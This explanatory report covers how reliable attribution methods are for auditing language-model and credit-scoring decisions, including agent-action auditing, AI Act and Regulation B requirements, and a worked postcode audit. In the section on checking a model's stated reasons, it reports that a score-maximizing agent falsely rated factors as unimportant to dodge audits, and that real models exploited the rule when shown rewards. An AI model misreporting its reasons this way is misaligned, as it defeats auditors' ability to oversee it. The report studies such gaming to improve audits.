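Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, does not remove all the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) attributes the rest to rounding in computer arithmetic and to parallel calculations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that users often can't control the relevant hardware settings. Token probabilities also vary between runs (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026), so ContextCite is not completely immune.

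This variation may be small in practice. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether open models can explain closed ones. It repeated its measurements on hosted models five times, using 3,270 prompts and removing one sentence at a time. Its estimates of how well the models' attributions matched had a standard deviation of at most 0.007 across repeats. But those estimates average over thousands of sentences, so the attribution for one applicant's file could vary much more.

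### Auditing an agent's actions

An agent's history can contain dozens of messages and tool results, and an auditor may want to know which of them led to an action. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that the answer depends on what the auditor asks about the action. If an agent cancels a flight reservation, the airline's policy may explain why it canceled, while the customer's first message explains where it got the reservation number.

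They built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions, each with one correct source step and usually several intermediate steps. Their method uses small open models as stand-ins for the agent's own model:

1. Ask a stand-in to choose between the agent's actual action and an alternative that leaves out the detail in question.
2. Calculate the gradient of its preference with respect to the embedding of each token in the history.
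3. Give more weight to tokens whose meaning is close to the question, and add up the scores within each step of the history.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, or 2.1–2.8 seconds per question. ContextCite took 64 forward passes and 10–16 seconds on the same stand-ins. The complete system combines three stand-ins, with a fourth small model to settle disagreements, and takes 7.4 seconds. It found the correct source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models that the researchers asked directly. The average hides large differences:

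| Question | Stand-in system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 86% | 54% |
| Where did this value come from? | 37% | 68% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 42% | 22% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 95% | 99% |

When the system misidentified the origin of a value, it usually chose a later step that repeated the value. An auditor tracing where an agent found an applicant's postcode would often get the wrong step.

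The stand-ins did not need to behave like the agent to rank the correct sources highly. Two Granite models were much worse than Qwen3.5-9B at reproducing its actions, yet they ranked the correct sources higher than Qwen3.5-9B did when explaining its own actions. This helps auditors who lack access to the agent's model, but the benchmark measures agreement with annotations, which GPT-5.6 drafted from the visible history and people checked. Liu and colleagues say that the traces are not claims about what caused the agent's model to act.

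Suppose two agents produce the same history and the same action, but one followed the policy and the other would have canceled anyway. The stand-ins receive identical inputs, so they return the same attribution for both agents. The method can show that a policy in the history covers the action, but not that the agent followed it. To test that, an auditor would have to remove the policy and rerun the agent. *Surrogate Fidelity* used a stricter standard, comparing open models' attributions with those of the hosted models. The attributions did not match perfectly, and random variation between runs explained almost none of the difference.

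### Checking a model's stated reasons

A language model can also simply state which factors influenced its answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, tested such statements on five commercial models, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model answered a question and rated every listed factor from 0 to 1. The researchers then changed one factor at a time, including those the model had rated as unimportant, and recorded how often the answer changed. If $p_j$ is the rating for factor j and $\hat D_j$ is the fraction of changes that altered the answer, the score for m factors is

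$$1-\frac1m\sum_j(p_j-\hat D_j)^2$$

| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.965 |
| Questions about several documents (HotpotQA) | 0.783 |
| Social-bias questions (BBQ) | 0.709 |
| Yes/no questions with listed evidence (StrategyQA) | 0.458 |

These scores are worse than they look because an uninformative answer that rates every factor 0.5 always scores at least 0.75. None of its ratings can be wrong by more than 0.5. On the last two tasks, the models' stated reasons were on average less accurate than this answer.

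Some of the error may come from the test. If two pieces of evidence support the same answer, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that truthfully reports using both loses points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changing one factor at a time misses interactions between factors. The estimates are also rough because they rest on only three changes per factor. If three random changes leave the answer the same, an auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than 63% of such changes would alter it.

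The errors on the bias questions are still worrying for a lender, because models often understated the influence of identity details such as race, gender and age. An auditor who tested only the factors a model named would probably miss that influence.

Testing only the named factors could also reward a model for leaving factors out. Suppose a model loses points for each inaccurate rating, and the auditor tests factors in proportion to their ratings. Random error in the test means that even an honest rating loses a little, so the model can score better by rating a factor zero and avoiding the test. In a simulation, an agent that maximized its score falsely reported zero for 37% of factors. Reserving 10% of the tests for factors chosen regardless of the ratings raised truthful reporting to about 98%.

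The right percentage depends on the case, though. If every factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor makes three changes per factor, the paper's formula requires 25% before honest ratings score better than rating everything zero. With 30 changes per factor, about 3% is enough. Real models exploited the rule reliably only when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each option, so there is little evidence so far that models do this unprompted. Testing some unnamed factors is still sensible, because omissions can be honest mistakes.

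### Rewording and rerunning

A reworded file should usually get a similar attribution, but there is little direct evidence on whether it does. There is some evidence that the wording of the test affects the results. When Zhang and colleagues changed how they edited the factors, the average scores barely moved, but the estimated effects of individual factors changed noticeably. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to know the effect of one factor, such as postcode.

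Importance ratings from language models can also vary between runs. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to score how useful personal attributes would be for predicting survey answers. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, averaged between 0.25 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect. With five runs, for example, those values would correspond to an average rank correlation of 0.06 to 0.38. The models were judging what predicts people's answers, so these results do not directly measure how stable a model's account of its own decision would be.

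An auditor can set a standard for agreement before looking at the results. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains uncertainty in language models, required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between repeated rankings of a prompt's sections, but an average overlap of only 0.75 among the top 20 tokens. It notes that meeting these thresholds would not show that the attributions identify meaningful evidence.

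None of these studies measured how much attributions change under both rewording and resampling on the leading models of late 2026. The ContextCite and SPEX results come mostly from much smaller models, and Zhang and colleagues ran the newer commercial models in their study only at temperature zero. An auditor of a current frontier model would therefore have to measure the stability of its attributions by rewording the file and repeating the attribution several times for each version.

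## What an audit can rest on an attribution

Laws in the European Union and the United States require lenders to explain some of their decisions, but the main provisions set no numerical standard for how stable an attribution must be. An auditor must therefore choose a standard and defend it, often against a lender with a stake in the result.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI, so it would cover the lender's model if the lender used it in the EU. *Article 11* requires the provider to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market. *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's general logic, "the relevance of the different parameters" and signed test reports. *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough for the organizations that use it to interpret its output. *Article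 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions.

None of these texts mentions attributions or limits how much an explanation may vary. Article 13 requires information about the accuracy and robustness of the system, but not of its explanations. Technical standards could eventually fill this gap, but they are late, which is one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the duties. For credit scoring, Articles 11 and 13 now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

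An applicant refused credit probably cannot rely on Article 86 yet. The article is not among the postponed provisions, so under the general rule in *Article 113* it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Even then, the Act will generally exempt systems already in use, unless their design later changes significantly. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the consumer organization BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions. An attribution without its baseline would not meet that standard, because the applicant would not know whom the lender had compared them with.

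In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. The official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, does not fix the number of reasons. A lender cannot just cite a low credit score, but it does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes an example in which the lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short.

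The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. In the linear lending model, all three of the refused applicant's features raised the risk score compared with the average applicant. If the features are independent and normally distributed, people who score exactly 0.9, the highest score the lender accepts, have an average income of −0.70, debt of 0.58 and postcode value of 0.47. Compared with them, the applicant's postcode added 0.61 to the score, while income and debt lowered it by 0.12 and 0.09. One accepted method therefore gives three reasons and the other gives only postcode, although neither calculation has sampling error.

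The CFPB has withdrawn two circulars on lenders' use of algorithms and AI. The first, from 2022, covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The second, published in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on a checklist of sample reasons that did not accurately describe their own. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the first as withdrawn in May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the documents withdrawn that month. The duty to give specific reasons comes from Regulation B, so it did not depend on the circulars.

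In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration published joint principles that give drug companies general guidance on good practice in using AI for drug development.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations lose their value when the people giving and receiving them have opposed interests. A developer looking for a bug wants the most informative explanation available. A lender facing a complaint wants one that the applicant cannot contest, and has four ways to influence it:

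- The attribution method. Four methods gave clearly different explanations of the same prediction by the same model.
- The method's settings, such as the size of LIME's neighborhood.
- The model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even where the predictions matched.
- The reference data. In an invented example with two groups of people, changing SHAP's background from one group to everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

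The refused applicant's case shows how much the reference data can matter. If the lender draws the background rows only from the applicant's own postcode area, they all share the applicant's postcode value, and postcode's SHAP value is exactly zero. That zero would be correctly calculated and the same in every rerun, but it would hide the largest difference between this applicant and the average one.

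The choice of model also affects advice to applicants. Bordt and colleagues generated explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher" for a typical person in the German Credit data. Fewer than half of the suggested changes that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. An applicant who followed the advice could be refused again if the lender had since replaced its model.

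A lender could also deliberately build a model whose explanations mislead.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single correct explanation, so an examiner can check only whether an explanation is consistent with the model's behavior. That check requires running the model, and they argue that an examiner who can run it should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly on data the examiner chooses.

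The argument about incentives is convincing, but auditors can partly overcome the lack of a single correct explanation. Once an auditor specifies the comparison, such as giving the refused applicant an average postcode, an attribution that gives the wrong effect for that change is mistaken. If the auditor also fixes the method, settings and reference data before seeing any results, the lender can no longer make three of the four choices.

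The choice of model is harder to take away from a lender. If several models are equally accurate, the lender could pick one that uses the local unemployment rate instead of the postcode default rate. The attribution for the postcode default rate would correctly be zero, but people from the same areas would still get worse scores.

### Naming a method and rating methods

Some researchers say that anyone who reports an explanation's stability to a regulator should name the attribution method, because one model can look more stable than another under one method and less stable under a different one. Whoever reports the result should then either repeat the test with several methods or limit the claim to what the named method computes.

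Naming the attribution method is easy and prevents misunderstandings. Requiring several methods to agree could lead an auditor to reject correct results. For example, the gradient and integrated gradients gave the refused applicant's income opposite signs, and both were correct. A second method is a useful check only when it should give the same answer as the first, as SHAP and integrated gradients should for a linear model with matching baselines.

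Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, instead try to rank methods by how well they suit the law. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including stability and the absence of false positives, then judged which properties each part of the AI Act requires. A method's score for an article is the average of its ratings for whichever of faithfulness, robustness and complexity the article requires. SHAP ranked first throughout, scoring 0.80 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for Article 11. They caution that a high score does not prove compliance.

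The ratings are expert judgments. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. SHAP received 5 for both faithfulness properties required by Article 86 and 4 for stability. The faithfulness ratings assume an exact calculation, and the stability rating is hard to reconcile with how often the top three features changed when Hwang and colleagues reran Kernel SHAP.

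Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the weights they gave to the legal requirements by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings. But they did not vary the ratings, which can matter more. SHAP's ratings for Article 86 average 1 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, which gives 0.80. Suppose an auditor lowers the faithfulness ratings to 4 because the software approximates SHAP values, and the stability rating to 2 because reruns disagree. The score becomes

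$$\frac{0.8+0.53+0.6}{3}=0.64$$

and SHAP falls from first place to fifth. The scale also makes weak methods look better than they are, since a method with the lowest rating on every property would still score 0.2. The ranking may help a lender decide which methods to consider, but it cannot show whether a particular SHAP report is reliable.

### Sensitivity auditing

Sensitivity auditing examines the assumptions, framing and interests behind a model as well as its numbers. Saltelli and colleagues developed it for mathematical models that inform public policy, and summarized it in seven rules. The table paraphrases the rules and applies them to an attribution report.

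| Rule | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Beware of mathematics used to impress | Would the conclusion change without the attribution? |
| Look for hidden assumptions | Who chose the baseline and the background data, and why? |
| Check whether anyone has exaggerated or understated the uncertainty | Do the scores have intervals, and does the ranking stay the same in a rerun? |
| Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do | Which reasonable settings would reverse the conclusion? |
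| Be transparent | Could an outsider repeat the analysis with the published code, seeds and settings? |
| Do the right sums | Does the score address the complaint or an easier question? |
| Explore the assumptions thoroughly | What happens when several settings change together? |

An auditor who follows the rule about calculating the right quantity would catch the lender that replaced postcode with unemployment. If the complaint is that the model penalizes people from poor areas, the auditor should measure the effect of all the features that describe the area, because a score for the postcode column alone, however precise, is not enough to test that complaint.

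The questions about assumptions and transparency address the problem that Bordt and colleagues raised. The auditor can ask for every method and setting the lender tried, because a lender that tried ten and reported one may have picked the most convenient result. The lender could still withhold some results, so the auditor should also rerun the analysis with their own settings.

Sensitivity auditing has no pass mark, and two careful auditors could reach different conclusions. But it requires them to state the assumptions they disagree on, which makes their disagreement easier to resolve.

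### What access each method needs

An auditor's options depend on how much of the system the lender makes available.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Records of past decisions | Study which features predict the model's output |
| Outputs for any input | Swap features, estimate Sobol indices, and run LIME or SHAP |
| The model's weights | Compute gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and derivative-based bounds |
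| The training process | Train copies with planted shortcuts, and measure how much retraining changes the attributions |

Attribution methods that need only a model's outputs can require many model runs. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures of 500 runs for one SHAP explanation and 5,000 for one LIME explanation. That is practical for a small credit model but can be expensive for a language model billed per query.

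Regulators do not automatically get everything in the table. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, they get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data, remotely where appropriate. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The article does not mention model weights, so a regulator might have to argue for access to the weights in order to compute gradients. For a bank's credit model, the regulator would usually be the national financial supervisor. A private auditor gets whatever access its contract with the lender allows.

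Auditors who cannot query a model sometimes train a stand-in to imitate it and explain the stand-in. Rawal and colleagues object that a different stand-in can give a different explanation, which leaves the result open to challenge. Their own method, Rule of Thumb, uses recorded inputs and outputs and needs no new queries:

1. Write the model's output as a sum of separate functions, one for each feature.
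2. Fit all the functions together while repeatedly hiding random sets of features, so that the sum gives a reasonable prediction whichever features are visible.
3. To explain one decision, read off the value of each feature's function for that applicant.

Each score measures how much knowing a feature helps to predict the model's output. This is useful to an auditor who has only records, but it cannot show that the model ignores postcode or any other feature. The linear lending model, for example, ignores local unemployment, which closely tracks postcode. If the fit hides each feature half the time, direct calculation gives postcode a score of 0.28 per standard deviation and unemployment 0.25. Unemployment scores nearly as high as postcode because it predicts the model's output nearly as well.

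### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a lender states that its model does not use postcode. The auditor can run the model but does not know its formula, which is the one from the earlier example where postcode matters only for people with debt above 2:

$$f(x)=-0.6\,x_{\text{income}}+\max(0,\;x_{\text{debt}}-2)\,x_{\text{postcode}}$$

The features are independent and normally distributed, and the numbers below are the results that an auditor should expect on average.

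1. **Define the claim and the inputs.** The auditor takes "does not use postcode" to mean that changing the postcode on an application never changes the score. The test will use 10,000 applications from the past year, with replacement postcodes drawn from other applications. The auditor changes the application form, not the processed data, so that any figure the lender looks up from the postcode changes too.
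2. **Test a dummy feature.** The auditor swaps a feature that the model never receives, such as a random number, and no score changes. If some scores had changed, the model's output might have been random, or the software might have altered the wrong column.
3. **Plant an effect.** A colleague takes a copy of the model and adds a postcode effect for one applicant in 1,000, without telling the auditor which applicants. The chance that 10,000 swaps include at least one of them is above 99.9%. If the auditor instead explained 500 random applicants, the chance would be only 39%.
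4. **Swap the postcodes.** About 230 of the 10,000 scores change, all for applicants with debt above 2.
5. **Measure the effect.** The original and swapped scores also give postcode's total index, which is 1.6% with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 2.3%. If the lender provides the weights, the average squared gradient gives an upper bound. It is also 1.6%, because the score is a straight line in postcode whenever debt is fixed, and its interval is narrower, at about 1.1% to 2.0%.
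6. **Try a second method.** With a large background sample, the average absolute SHAP value is 0.48 for income and 0.007 for postcode.

The swaps decide the matter because the claim covers every applicant. A single changed score refutes it once the dummy test has ruled out random variation. The total index and the SHAP average would have been less clear. An auditor who dismissed every input with a bound below 5% would have cleared postcode.

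Postcode also has a large effect on a few people, which the small population figure doesn't show. Among applicants with debt above 2, postcode accounts for 41% of the variance in scores. Swapping their postcodes changes their scores by an average of 0.42, as much as a change of 0.7 standard deviations in income. These applicants are realistic, because debt and postcode are independent here and heavily indebted people live in every kind of area.

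If no score had changed, the auditor could have been 95% confident that fewer than one swap in 3,300 would change a score. The planted effect would then have been essential, because software that failed to swap the postcodes would also have found no changes. The lender's claim would have been well supported for applicants like those in the sample, but not for any group the sample left out.

Attributions add some detail to this audit. Postcode's SHAP value is about 1.0 for an applicant with a postcode value of 2 and debt of 3, but less than 0.01 for an applicant with the same postcode and debt of 0.4. A plot of these values against debt would show the auditor at which debt levels postcode matters and that a worse postcode raises the risk score, but the list of applicants whose scores changed already shows most of this.

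Attributions are more useful when the auditor does not know which feature to suspect. For a model with 300 features, swapping each feature on 10,000 applications takes about 3 million runs. Computing the gradient once for each application covers all 300 features and takes as much computation as 40,000 to 60,000 runs. The model uses any feature with a nonzero gradient, and the auditor can then measure that feature's effect with swaps. But a feature with a zero gradient may still affect the output, especially if the model's output changes in jumps.

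The swaps also would not detect whether the model uses another field on the form, such as the branch where the person applied, as a substitute for postcode. If the complaint is about discrimination by area, the auditor should list every feature that could reveal where the applicant lives and swap them together.
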